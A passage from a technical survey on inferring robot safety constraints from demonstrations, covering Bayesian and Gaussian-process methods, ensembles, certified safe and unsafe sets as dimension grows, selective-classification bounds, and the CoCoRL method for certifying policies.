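This fails if a demonstration rules out too many labelings at once. In the 5×5 grid, the first demonstration and its shorter paths leave only about 1 in 2,900 of the possible labelings. If the learner starts with 1,000 random labelings, there is a 71% chance that none remains.

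The learner can avoid this by adding the evidence in small steps. Each of the seven cells in the first demonstration rules out half of the labelings, so about 500 particles survive each step. The learner can then add the shorter paths one at a time. The number of updates grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the data shrink F, whereas without these steps the number of particles would have to grow in proportion to that factor.

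The particles start spread over the whole parameter space, so they can cover several pieces of F. But a small piece may lose all its particles by chance, and the random steps may not reach it again. If each of N separate obstacles has two possible explanations, F has 2^N pieces. With twenty obstacles, F has more than a million pieces, and a thousand particles can't represent them all.

### Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning

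A soft version of F gives every constraint some probability and lowers the probability of those that explain the demonstrations badly. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) computes such a distribution from demonstrations. The method can learn from partial trajectories, separate state-action pairs and suboptimal demonstrators, and it also works in stochastic environments.

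Unlike with F, a single bad label doesn't exclude the true constraint. But some samples may not fit the data exactly, so their agreement wouldn't be a certificate even if a learner could draw all of them. The result also depends on the prior and on an assumed link between the demonstrator's behavior and the reward.

Bayesian methods for learning rewards are closely related to constraint sampling. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner can leave the environment's transition probabilities out of the likelihood because they cancel in Bayes' rule. It still has to know how likely the expert's actions are under each candidate reward. With constraints, changing one grid cell from safe to unsafe can change the best route, so the learner may have to solve the planning problem again to find out how likely the demonstrated actions are.

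A Markov chain that changes one cell at a time needs at least a million proposals to consider every cell of a six-dimensional grid with ten cells per axis. Papadimitriou and colleagues reduce this computation by learning constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combining them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their method as using discrete spaces, and lists methods for continuous spaces based on variational inference, confidence estimates and generative models.

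Variational inference replaces the true distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. This is usually much faster, but the samples can only follow distributions in that family. In the interval example, a distribution with one peak must either leave out one of the two pieces of F or put probability on the gap between them.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attaches a measure of confidence to the estimated constraint so that users can decide whether to rely on it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats the safety of undemonstrated states as probabilistic. Its method gives demonstrated actions high values and, on average, keeps the values of actions in other states lower. This produces a cautious policy but not a set of consistent constraints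 that one could check.

Zhang and colleagues point out that uncertainty-aware methods of this kind still need new data from the environment during training, and a robot might have to break the constraint to collect it. Their own method avoids this but returns only one constraint.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Another way to get several candidate constraints is to train the same neural network m times from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. This is easy in high dimensions because it takes only m training runs, but the networks can't be treated as samples from F. Training may leave some errors on the data, and nobody knows the probability with which it produces each network, so the bound for independent draws doesn't apply. Even if it did, ten networks that all mark a point safe would show only that its risk is at most 30%.

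A flexible network family also contains far more constraints than training will find. For almost any undemonstrated point, some network in the family fits all the data and marks that point unsafe, so the exact guaranteed-safe set is little more than the demonstrated states. The same is true of boxes when the learner allows one more box than necessary. If ten networks agree about a point far from the data, they agree because they share an architecture and training procedure, and their agreement may not reflect the real constraint.

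Disagreement can also be partly a design choice. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a method for teaching robots by letting an expert intervene, uses disagreement within an ensemble of policies to decide what is safe. The threshold is difficult to set in advance, so the method trains the ensemble to keep its disagreement near a chosen level. It also keeps the members from all matching the expert's action perfectly, which would make the ensemble less useful as a statistical model. This is sensible for deciding when to ask for help, but it makes disagreement a weaker measure of how many constraints fit the data.

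*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble as a finite list of scenarios for each action's value. For each state, it builds an uncertainty set from these scenarios and looks for a policy that does well over the whole set. If this method were applied to constraints, a set larger than the list of samples would partly make up for missing members of F, but the learner would still have to choose the set's size.

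### Gaussian-process constraints

Chou and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to the places where demonstrations touch the unknown constraint. They define the safe set as the points where the function g is zero or negative, and they learn g in several steps:

1. For each state of a demonstration, a linear program checks whether the optimality conditions can hold there without the unknown constraint. If they can't, the constraint must be active, so g = 0 at that state.
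2. Another linear program finds the direction in which g increases fastest there, which is the direction into the unsafe set.
3. Two further checks test whether the data allow any other direction. The method keeps only the states where the direction is unique.
4. The Gaussian process is trained on the zero values and the directions, with a penalty for marking demonstrated states unsafe.

The problems in the first three steps took half a second to solve. In the last step, the model can't treat the demonstrations as certainly safe, because a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to every value. Functions drawn from the model can therefore contradict the data, and strictly speaking no point is guaranteed safe.

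The model instead gives each point a mean and a standard deviation. The cautious version counts a point as safe only if the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations is at most zero. If the model is right, the chance that such a point is unsafe is at most 1%. The table gives the percentage of states that each version mislabeled.

| Unsafe set | n | Demonstrations | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly safe, cautious | Wrongly unsafe, mean | Wrongly unsafe, cautious |
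|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a hollow cup | 2 | 4 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.02 | 4.7 |
| High ground, for a car | 2 | 9 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 66.3 |
| Two boxes, for a quadrotor | 3 | 24 | 3.2 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 87.2 |
| Tree, for a quadrotor | 3 | 25 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 37.8 |
| Obstacle for a three-joint arm | 3 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.003 | 0.7 | 73.5 |

The mean is accurate. The cautious version almost never marks an unsafe state safe, but it rejects most of the map in three of the five tests. Chou and colleagues consider this partly desirable, because it keeps the robot near the demonstrations and away from constraints the demonstrations didn't reveal. Many of the states the mean wrongly marks safe are inside obstacles, where no demonstration can go. These errors are less dangerous than errors at the boundary, since a robot would normally have to cross the boundary to reach those states.

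A neural network trained on the same data wrongly marked 11% to 53% of states safe. It had only about 100 training points and failed to fit the directions. A union of boxes was exact for the quadrotor's two boxes, because the learner was given the number of boxes, but it wrongly marked 6% to 23% of states safe in the other tests.

The values of g at all the states on a path have a joint Gaussian distribution, so a planner can compute the probability that the whole path is safe without sampling constraints. Chou and colleagues required this probability to be at least 90%, and the plans they show for the car and for the quadrotor near the tree satisfied the true constraints. Planning took between 90 seconds and 3 minutes on average.

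This also avoids the problem of the 1,000 doors, since the probability is correct for every path at once, whichever one the planner picks. But this relies on the true constraint being a typical draw from the Gaussian process. Boxes are a poor match because the model favors smooth functions. The learned version of the two boxes had ripples near the edges.

The method needs dense data to be certain about the boundary, and the amount it needs grows quickly with the dimension. At ten points along each direction of the boundary, it needs 10 points in the plane and 100,000 in six dimensions. Each of those 100,000 points contributes one value and six direction components, so the model would need a matrix with 700,000 rows, which would take about 4 terabytes to store. Approximate methods can reduce the computation, but not the number of places on the boundary that demonstrations have to touch. Zhang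 and colleagues also object that these models, like the KKT program, need the robot's equations of motion.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If data are scarce, a learner can use the disagreement among its samples to decide which demonstrations to request. In the 5×5 grid, three constraints remain at the end because at least one of the two disputed cells is unsafe. The learner could ask for a demonstration that starts in the first cell. If the demonstrator agrees, that cell is safe, so the other must be unsafe and only one constraint is left. If the demonstrator refuses because the cell is unsafe, two are left. However, the methods so far don't use refusals as data.

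Qiu and colleagues do this with functions drawn from a Gaussian process. The model's uncertainty at a point depends mainly on how far away the data are, so uncertainty alone can't show where the boundary might be. Each drawn function has a definite boundary, and the method places a start and goal around the most uncertain point on that boundary.

They search in two directions, because the boundary might curve either way, so the demonstrator gets two tasks for each sampled function. The start and goal have to be safe under that function, but their required probability of being safe under the model is only 55%, or 30% for one of the points in the second search, so a person giving the demonstrations would have to be able to reject a task.

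The samples also use a scale factor, usually 0.3 or 0.15, that controls how far each function deviates from the mean. With the usual scaling, a factor of 1 would give true draws from the model, so these samples probably agree with each other far more than true draws would. That may be good for suggesting tasks, but it would make their agreement even weaker evidence of safety.

The baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations between random starts and goals. Both versions were tested on 2,500 random points, or 27,000 for the quadcopter.

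| Robot | State dimension | n | Errors, chosen tasks | Errors, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, four obstacles | 4 | 2 | 0.4–2.4% | 1.0–3.5% |
| Unicycle, three obstacles | 4 | 2 | 0–0.4% | 0.9–5.1% |
| Point robot in space | 6 | 3 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Seven-joint arm | 7 | 7 | not reported | not reported |

Choosing the tasks reduced the errors in every case, with the smallest gain on a rectangular obstacle (2.4% compared with 3.1%). By default, the method runs two rounds of requests after the initial demonstrations, but Qiu and colleagues don't state how many demonstrations this produced. The results therefore show that choosing the tasks improves the constraints, but not how many fewer demonstrations are needed.

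The arm test is the only one whose constraint space has more than three dimensions, and it includes an experiment on a real robot. Qiu and colleagues show three-dimensional slices in which their method made fewer errors than the baseline, but they give no overall accuracy because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

Accuracy would not have been very informative there anyway. The simulated obstacle was an ellipsoid, which fills only 3.7% of the smallest box around it in seven dimensions, compared with 79% in two dimensions. A model that marked every point in that box safe would be 96% accurate without learning anything about the obstacle.

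## How much can be certified as dimension grows

Even when a learner computes both guaranteed sets exactly, they can be too small to use. Their size depends only on the data and the assumed family, so a faster solver doesn't help. The natural measure is the certified fraction, the share of the true safe set that lies in the guaranteed-safe set, or the share of the true unsafe set that lies in the guaranteed-unsafe set. How quickly this fraction falls with the dimension n depends on the shape of the constraint and on which side of the boundary the learner wants to certify.

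### The inside of a safe box

If the safe set is a box, the guaranteed-safe set is the smallest box around the demonstrated states. Chou and colleagues don't calculate its expected size, but the calculation is short assuming N demonstrated states are drawn independently and uniformly from the true box.

1. On any one axis, N random points divide the true interval into N + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length.
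2. The smallest interval around the points misses only the two gaps at the ends, so it covers (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the true interval on average.
3. The axes are independent, so the expected certified fraction is ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^n.

| | n = 6 | n = 30 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected certified fraction from 100 states | 89% | 55% | 14% |
| Chance that a random start and goal both lie in the certified box | 79% | 30% | 2% |
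| States needed to certify 90% on average | 114 | 570 | 1,900 |

With N demonstrated states in n dimensions, the certified fraction is close to e^(−2n/N), so keeping it constant requires N to grow in proportion to n. About 19 states per dimension are enough to certify 90%. By comparison, a grid with ten cells per axis would need a demonstration in 900,000 cells to certify 90% of a six-dimensional space.

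Volume also makes the result look worse than it is. With 100 states in 100 dimensions, the certified box has only 14% of the true box's volume but is about 98% as wide along every axis. The uncertified part is a thin layer next to the faces. Since the certified set is a box, the straight path between any two points in it is also certified.

If the N old states and a new one are drawn independently from the same distribution, even or not, the chance that the new state falls outside the certified box is at most 2n/(N + 1). The new state is outside the box only if it alone has the largest or smallest value of some coordinate among all N + 1 states. At most 2n states can meet that condition, and the new state is as likely as any other to be one of them. For 100 old states in six dimensions, the bound is about 12%.

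The independence assumption is harder to satisfy, since each state of a trajectory is close to the one before. The cup task had seven demonstrations of six states each. If only the 14 starts and goals counted as independent, the formula would give 42%, and if all 42 states did, it would give 75%. The actual figure was 100%, because Chou and colleagues chose demonstrations that touched the limits. A state that touches a limit fixes that side of the box exactly. One state can touch several limits at once, so two demonstrated states in opposite corners would certify the whole box in any dimension.

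### The outside of a safe box

The outside of the box is much harder to certify than the inside, because a safe state shows that all n of its coordinates are acceptable, while an unsafe state shows only that at least one isn't.

Suppose the safe box covers half of each axis, and the learner has already certified all of it. Consider a point k that breaks only one limit. The learner can use another unsafe state to prove that k is unsafe only if that state lies in the smallest box containing the safe box and k. The state must therefore respect the limits in the other n − 1 coordinates and break the same limit as k by no more than k does. A random state respects each of the other limits with probability 1/2, and meets the condition on the broken limit with probability at most 1/2. The chance that it meets all these conditions is therefore at most 2^−n, which is 1 in 64 in six dimensions and about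 one in a billion in thirty. Drawing only from the unsafe states barely changes these numbers.

Points that break several limits are a little easier to certify, but not enough to matter. If the safe box is centered, a box stretched to include a random point covers on average 9/16 of each axis. The probability that a random unsafe state can be used to certify a random unsafe point as unsafe is then 1.7% in six dimensions and about 1 in 32 million in thirty.

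Lower-cost trajectories are much better evidence than random unsafe states because they tend to violate limits in few coordinates. Suppose a demonstrated state is at one limit and has room to spare in every other coordinate. If the learner moves only that state, by less than the spare room, the resulting lower-cost trajectory can violate only that limit. Its other states come from the demonstration, so they are already in the certified box. If the moved state also stays within the certified range in its other coordinates, the learner can conclude that every state at least as far past that limit is unsafe, whatever its other coordinates.

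One such trajectory per limit is enough to certify nearly the whole unsafe set. That takes 12 trajectories in six dimensions and 60 in thirty, instead of billions of random states. This helps explain why the unsafe set was nearly exact for the arm and exact for the quadrotor.

Larger changes to a demonstration lose this advantage because they can break several limits at once. So can small changes to a state that is already at several limits. If a state is at ten limits and a change has an independent, even chance of breaking each one, it will break a given limit and no others only about once in a thousand tries. A demonstrated state in a corner of the box is therefore excellent evidence that states inside the box are safe, but poor evidence that states outside it are unsafe.

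The learner can sometimes avoid the problem by changing one coordinate at a time. If the cost is the sum of squared steps in the constraint space, it adds up over coordinates, so straightening the path in one coordinate lowers it. This works only if the dynamics let the robot move in that coordinate alone, and it doesn't work for the arm, whose cost is measured in joint space.

### When the box is an obstacle

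If the unsafe set is the box, the two kinds of evidence swap roles. Known unsafe states quickly certify the inside of the obstacle, but demonstrated states certify little of the free space around it. This is the worse case for a robot, because it has to plan in free space.

Suppose a centered obstacle covers half of each axis, and the learner already knows its entire interior. A point is guaranteed safe if the smallest box enclosing both the obstacle and the point contains a demonstrated state. By the calculation above, 42 random safe states would certify at most 70% of the free space in six dimensions and about one millionth of it in thirty.

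Well-placed demonstrations fix this too. A state that touches the middle of a box's face certifies everything beyond that face, so 2n such contacts, one on each face, certify all the free space. But the shortest path around a box usually bends at an edge, where two faces meet. A state at an edge is at the limit in two coordinates, so it certifies only the region beyond both faces. Demonstrations that minimize path length therefore tend to touch obstacles where contact certifies less.

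### Learners that never make a mistake

Learning theory has studied the same question since the 1980s. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, defined a learner whose output is a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if "yes" and "no" are never wrong. It is useful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of the examples. A learner that consults the consistent set is always reliable if its family contains the truth, so the only question is whether it is useful.

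Rivest and Sloan got useful answers for complicated logical rules by having a teacher break each rule into simple parts and teach one part per lesson. Each part has a limited number of candidates, so the learner can keep all that fit the data and answer only when they agree. Rivest and Sloan's example is the tax definition of a dependent, which combines conditions on age, income and family relationship.

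Similarly, a safe box would be easy to learn if a person said which limit each unsafe state broke. The problem would split into n separate one-dimensional problems, and the factor of 2^−n would disappear. People naturally say things like "You tilted the cup too far," but none of the methods for learning from demonstrations described so far uses this kind of feedback.

Without such help, no finite number of examples is enough to learn boxes reliably and usefully, as Kivinen (1992) showed in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner must succeed for every distribution of examples, and under some distributions no unsafe example helps in judging another. Suppose the safe set is the unit square and all unsafe examples lie on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). Along this line, one coordinate rises as the other falls, so a box stretched from the square to one point on the line never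 contains another. A new point on the line is therefore always undecided, however many the learner has seen.

This is consistent with the bound of 2n/(N + 1), which also holds for every distribution, because that bound covers only safe states. A learner can certify the inside of a box from a moderate number of examples even though it can't certify the outside.

Kivinen also found that the number of examples needed stays high when they are uniformly distributed, and that for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, it grows faster than any polynomial in the number of attributes. Such a list is the yes-or-no version of a safe box, and a random negative example usually breaks many of its conditions at once.

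El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the same subject in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier may reject an example instead of labeling it, and its coverage is the probability that it doesn't reject. They proved that, among strategies guaranteed never to err, answering only when all rules in the version space agree has the highest coverage. If a learner answers on a point where two consistent rules disagree, either rule might be the true one, so the answer might be wrong. The same argument applies to constraints, so no algorithm can enlarge the guaranteed sets without more data or stronger assumptions.

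For a finite family of rules and m random labeled examples, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (ln 2 · min(number of rules, number of possible examples) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

On a six-dimensional grid with a million cells, where every labeling is possible, this bound gives 90% coverage with 95% confidence after about 7 million random labeled cells. The number is the same for boxes on that grid, because there are 28 billion boxes and only a million cells. A learner that picks any consistent box and accepts a 10% error rate needs only about 270 examples, because the number needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Never being wrong can therefore require thousands of times more data. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor for some families, though it is far too pessimistic for the inside of a box.

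They also describe strategies between these extremes, which answer on more examples and accept some risk. Suppose a learner is guaranteed to certify half of the examples but must answer on three quarters. Their bound on its error rate is then two thirds of the bound for a learner that answers on all of them.

### Halfspaces

A halfspace, the region on one side of a flat boundary, is much harder to certify than a box, even though it is a simpler constraint. In 30 dimensions, a halfspace has 31 unknown numbers and a box has 60.

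El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some distributions coverage is zero after any number of examples. In their construction, the examples lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with the boundary between them. All consistent halfspaces agree inside a polygon whose corners are examples on an arc. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so a new example has no chance of falling inside it.

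Evenly spread examples do better, but only in low dimensions. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) studied examples drawn evenly from an n-dimensional ball. If nearly all of them are safe, the learner can certify only the convex hull of the safe ones, and it needs about (1/ε)^((n+1)/2) examples to leave at most a fraction ε of the ball undecided. Ignoring factors that depend only on the dimension, ε = 10% requires about 3,200 examples in six dimensions and 3 × 10^15 in thirty. Letting the learner choose which points to ask about lowers the exponent only to (n − 1)/2.

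No placement of the examples avoids this. Suppose N points lie in a ball centered at the origin, and x is in their convex hull. Since x is a weighted average of the points, at least one of them, v, satisfies v·x ≥ x·x, so x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to v. The N smaller balls, one for each point, therefore cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, so in n dimensions the hull fills at most N/2^n of the large ball's volume. In 30 dimensions, 100 safe states certify less than one ten-millionth of it.

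A box has 2n faces with known directions, so at most 2n demonstrated states determine the certified set. Halfspaces differ because they can face in any direction, and each direction needs its own evidence.

Unsafe examples can help. If the line segment from a known unsafe state to another point passes through the convex hull of the safe states, that point must be safe, because a segment between two unsafe points can't cross a safe one. Evenly spread examples in a ball are a bad case when almost none of them are unsafe. But having many examples of both kinds isn't always enough, because the learner has them on the two arcs and its coverage is still zero.

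Comparison questions help more. Hopkins and colleagues let the learner ask which of two points is further toward the positive side of the boundary. This reduces the required number of examples to about n/ε, up to logarithmic factors, for a wide range of distributions, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. With ε = 10%, that is on the order of 60 examples in six dimensions and 300 in thirty. A person could probably say which of two cup positions is closer to spilling, but a demonstration doesn't contain that information directly.

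Several results relax other parts of the problem:

- For a mixture of Gaussian distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound the number of examples that determine the version space by roughly (log m)^n. Coverage therefore approaches 100% as m grows, but slowly. With a million examples in six dimensions, (log m)^n is about 7 million, so the bound doesn't yet guarantee anything.
- El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, connect coverage to the number of questions a learner has to ask. A learner already knows the labels of the points it can certify, so it only needs to ask about the rest. For Gaussian mixtures, this exponentially reduces the number of labels needed for a given accuracy.
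- Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis (2024), in *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, use a weaker meaning of "reliable", in which one type of error is costlier than the other. For a fixed accuracy, their algorithm's data and running time grow only polynomially with the dimension. For a robot, the costly error would be marking an unsafe state safe. The result keeps such errors rare but doesn't rule them out, so it gives no certificate.
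- *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) studies learners that may abstain when the test points come from a different distribution than the training data. This happens whenever a robot plans a task unlike those in its demonstrations. Exact certificates stay correct there, but coverage can be much lower than the formulas above suggest, because they assume that future states resemble the demonstrated ones.

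### Richer and poorer families

A state is certified as safe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations allows it. Adding possible constraints to a family can only enlarge the consistent set, so a larger family never certifies more than a smaller one it contains. The table shows how much 100 random safe states can certify in 30 dimensions if the learner has no evidence of unsafe states.

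| Assumed family | Unknown numbers | Certified by 100 safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Safe box | 60 | 55% of the box on average |
| Safe halfspace in any direction | 31 | less than one ten-millionth of a ball |
| Any convex safe set | no limit | less than one ten-millionth of a ball |
| Any set | no limit | only the 100 states |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how rich a constraint class is. Halfspaces have the fewest parameters, yet no more can be certified for them than for the class of all convex sets.

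If the family is too poor to contain the true safe set, the learner makes the opposite mistake and certifies unsafe states. Suppose the true safe set is a ball, but the learner assumes it is a box. As demonstrations spread through the ball, the certified set grows toward the smallest box around it. In six dimensions the ball fills only 8% of that box, so in the limit about 92% of the certified volume is unsafe. In 30 dimensions the ball fills about 2 parts in 10^14 of the box. Only an unsafe trajectory that lies wholly inside the certified box would reveal the mistake, and there may not be one.

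*Agnostic* methods, which don't assume that the family contains the true rule, can't fix this. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that a learner can match the best rule in its family if it may abstain on a region that shrinks as the data grow. But when the safe set is a ball, even the best box mislabels some points, and a robot relying on it would make the same errors. Wiener and El-Yaniv also note that the strategy is computationally hard because it has to minimize errors exactly.

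Knowing which coordinates interact can help, even without assuming that the safe set is a box. Suppose the position and the orientation of a robot's hand each have to stay in some convex set, and neither limit depends on the other. The learner can then use two three-dimensional hulls instead of one six-dimensional hull. At the rate that Hopkins and colleagues use for a ball, halving the uncertified share takes about 4 times as many examples in three dimensions and 11 times as many in six. The limits are no longer independent if, for example, the hand may tilt further when it is far from a person.

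### Planning only where safety is guaranteed

In their 2020 work on uncertain constraints, Chou and colleagues judge that planning only in space that is guaranteed safe is impossible in most realistic scenarios. They criticize earlier work on constraint learning, including their own, for assuming that demonstrations give enough information to plan confidently.

The numbers above don't support this judgment for a single safe box, which is the form that limits on tilt, speed or position often take. A few hundred varied states certify most of a box even in 30 dimensions, and demonstrations that reach the limits can certify all of it. The certified set is also connected, so a planner doesn't get stuck between separate regions.

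The judgment fits obstacles much better. In Chou and colleagues' example of a cluttered home, the trouble comes from the number of obstacles, not from high dimension, since the obstacles are in ordinary three-dimensional space. Suppose each obstacle has an independent 80% chance that demonstrations have certified the side a route needs. A route past ten obstacles then has only an 11% chance of being fully certified. The planner can look for other routes, but each has the same problem.

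Even that assumes the learner knows how many boxes it needs to describe the furniture. If it allows for one box more than it needs, it can certify only the demonstrated states. If obstacles have a known minimum size, certifying a typical point would still require at least eight demonstrated states around it, and few people would move a robot arm through every part of a room densely enough to provide them.

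## Reinforcement learning, chosen features and language models

The certified fraction depends on the dimension of the constraint space. The state dimension matters only for generating lower-cost trajectories. With ten cells per axis, a grid over the quadrotor's three constrained angular velocities has 1,000 cells, while a grid over its twelve-dimensional state would have a trillion.

### Choosing the features

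In the slope experiment by Chou and colleagues, n is 1. The car's state has three dimensions, its position and heading, but the map to the constraint space returns just the slope of the ground at the car's position. One demonstration was enough to recover the slope of 0.05 at which the car slips, because every state in it is evidence about that threshold.

If the learner also assumes that the rule is a threshold, slope works like the tilt of the cup. The limit lies between the steepest demonstrated slope and the steepest slope on a lower-cost trajectory. The resulting certificates hold on the whole map, including hills the car never visited.

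Chou and colleagues used 30 independent cells instead of a threshold, so their method can certify much less. Slope changes gradually along a path, so a trajectory that reaches a slope of 0.08 also crosses the cell just above 0.05. If that cell is unsafe, that alone explains why the trajectory is unsafe, and the steeper cells stay undecided. The exact recovery therefore presumably came from the preference for smooth labelings.

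A certificate in the constraint space holds for the real system only if the features determine safety, meaning that states with the same features are either all safe or all unsafe. Suppose the car slips at a slope of 0.05 on dry ground but 0.03 on wet ground, and the feature map returns only the slope. After a dry demonstration that reaches 0.049, the learner certifies a slope of 0.04 as safe everywhere, but the car slips on that slope when the ground is wet.

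Another demonstration might expose the mistake. If a driver detours around a wet slope of 0.04, the direct route is better under the driver's objective, and the dry demonstration marked all its slopes safe, so no constraint fits the data. This contradiction shows that something is missing, but not what. A learner that resolves such conflicts by dropping the unsafe trajectory, as Chou and colleagues do, discards this evidence.

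Including an irrelevant feature doesn't make the certificates wrong, but it increases the amount of data needed. With a safe box, each extra feature requires only about 19 more random states for 90% coverage. With halfspaces, each extra feature roughly triples the number of examples needed, at the rate Hopkins and colleagues give for points in a ball. Including a feature that might not matter is therefore usually worthwhile if the constraint is a box, but needs more thought if the constraint can tilt in any direction.

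The map can also magnify errors. With continuous motion, the learner may mislabel points up to some distance from the true unsafe set. Chou and colleagues show that in the constraint space this margin is multiplied by a factor L, the most the features can change per unit of distance in the state space. If the slope can change by 0.01 per unit and an unsafe trajectory is ten units long, the margin is 0.1, twice the limit the learner is trying to find.

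### Certifying whole policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that collect reward, and its rule for choosing them is called a policy. Constraints in this field often limit how much of something may happen on average, instead of forbidding states. For example, a car might be allowed to exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of its steps.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, present a method for this setting called CoCoRL. It describes each policy π by its expected feature counts,

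f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where f(sₜ, aₜ) lists the d features of the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. These d numbers are the coordinates of the constraint space. A demonstration is now a whole policy, and it only has to be safe. It doesn't have to be close to the cheapest, and the learner doesn't need to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

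Each unknown constraint limits a weighted sum of the counts. If two policies satisfy the constraint, so does any average of their counts. Every policy whose counts lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated counts is therefore safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed safe, since the true safe set might be exactly the hull.

To test a policy π against k demonstrations π₁, …, πₖ, the learner solves this problem:

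find weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none of them negative, such that

- the weights add up to 1,
- Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ) = f(π).

This is a linear program with k unknowns and d + 1 equations, so it stays fast when d is large. Finding the best policy inside the hull takes more computation with the method of Lindner and colleagues, who compute the hull's faces and give them to a standard solver as constraints. In the worst case the number of faces grows like k^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With 200 demonstrations, k^⌊d/2⌋ is 40,000 for four features, 1.6 billion for nine and about 3 × 10^34 for thirty.

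The paper keeps the hull small by repeatedly adding the demonstration farthest from it and stopping when the rest are close. This is safe because leaving out points only shrinks the certified set. For problems small enough to solve with a linear program, a planner could avoid using the faces by treating the weights λ as extra unknowns, although the paper doesn't do this.

#### How many demonstrations it takes

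The hull of random points fills almost none of a high-dimensional set. When each demonstrator is optimal for some linear reward, the hull of the demonstrations fills more of the true safe set, because they lie at its corners. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of demonstrations needed before the certified set probably contains the best policy for a new random reward. For a safe set with 100 corners and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 15,000 demonstrations.

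A tighter calculation from the same proof gives about 740 demonstrations. The chance that a particular corner is the best one for the new reward and is missing from k demonstrations is at most 1/(e·k), so the total over 100 corners is at most 100/(e·k). In both calculations, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of corners, and a thirty-dimensional box has more than a billion. If the safe set were known to be a box, the learner would need to find only its 60 limits.

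Counts estimated from real data are also only approximate. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and there are four constraints and 200 demonstrated policies. To be 95% confident that no certified policy exceeds a limit by more than 0.1, the learner needs about 48,000 recorded runs of each demonstrated policy. (The formula in the paper gives about 19,000 for four features, but its proof leaves out a square.) This problem disappears if every recorded run stays within the limits on its own.

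#### Policies that are guaranteed unsafe

With optimal demonstrators, the learner can also certify some policies as unsafe. Suppose three demonstrations have the counts (2, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 4). The second demonstrator's linear reward must have ranked (4, 2) at least as high as the other two. The step from (4, 2) to (6, 1) combines the directions that lead from the other two points to (4, 2), so a policy at (6, 1) would have earned more, and the demonstrator would have chosen it if it were safe. The point (5, 3) is undecided, because the demonstrations don't show how far the safe set extends beyond the edge between (4, 2) and (2, 4).

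Lindner and colleagues prove that this construction finds every policy that is guaranteed unsafe, as long as no demonstrator was indifferent between all the demonstrated policies. But it needs exactly optimal demonstrations, whereas the hull only needs safe ones. Safe boxes have the same asymmetry.

#### Gridworld and driving results

The baselines in the experiments learned the constraint as a penalty in the reward. Lindner and colleagues show that for some constraints no penalty works. For example, if there is one state and two actions, and each action is allowed at most half of the time, the only safe policy chooses between them evenly. A reward that favors one action makes this policy suboptimal, and a reward that treats them equally makes always choosing the first action just as good, though that breaks a limit.

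The first test used 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, which approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the penalty methods learned safe policies.

A simpler baseline, which picked the best demonstrated policy for the new task, matched CoCoRL exactly until the environment changed. This was expected. The features counted how often the agent visited each of the 500 cell-action pairs, so every reward was linear in them, and a linear reward is maximized at a corner of the hull, which is a demonstrated policy. The hull became useful when the agent moved from a grid with random slips to one without them. A demonstrated policy has different counts in the new grid and can break a limit, while CoCoRL checks the counts that a policy would have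 there.

The second test was a simulated intersection, where the true limits applied to driving too fast, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. Lindner and colleagues gave the learner only these four of the nine features, which in effect revealed which ones mattered. They did so because, with all nine, the learner would have needed more varied demonstrations to establish that the other five were harmless.

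With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies that were safe and earned high rewards. After learning from cars that turned left or right, it could drive straight, which the copying baseline couldn't do. Every policy the optimizer found inside the hull was safe. When it found none, the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection, so some of the safety came from not entering it. A run took about five hours, nearly all of it spent optimizing policies.

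Each true limit applied to a single feature. A learner that assumed this could have certified every policy that keeps each of its four counts at or below the highest value demonstrated for that feature. That set contains the hull and is usually much larger.

### Methods that return one constraint

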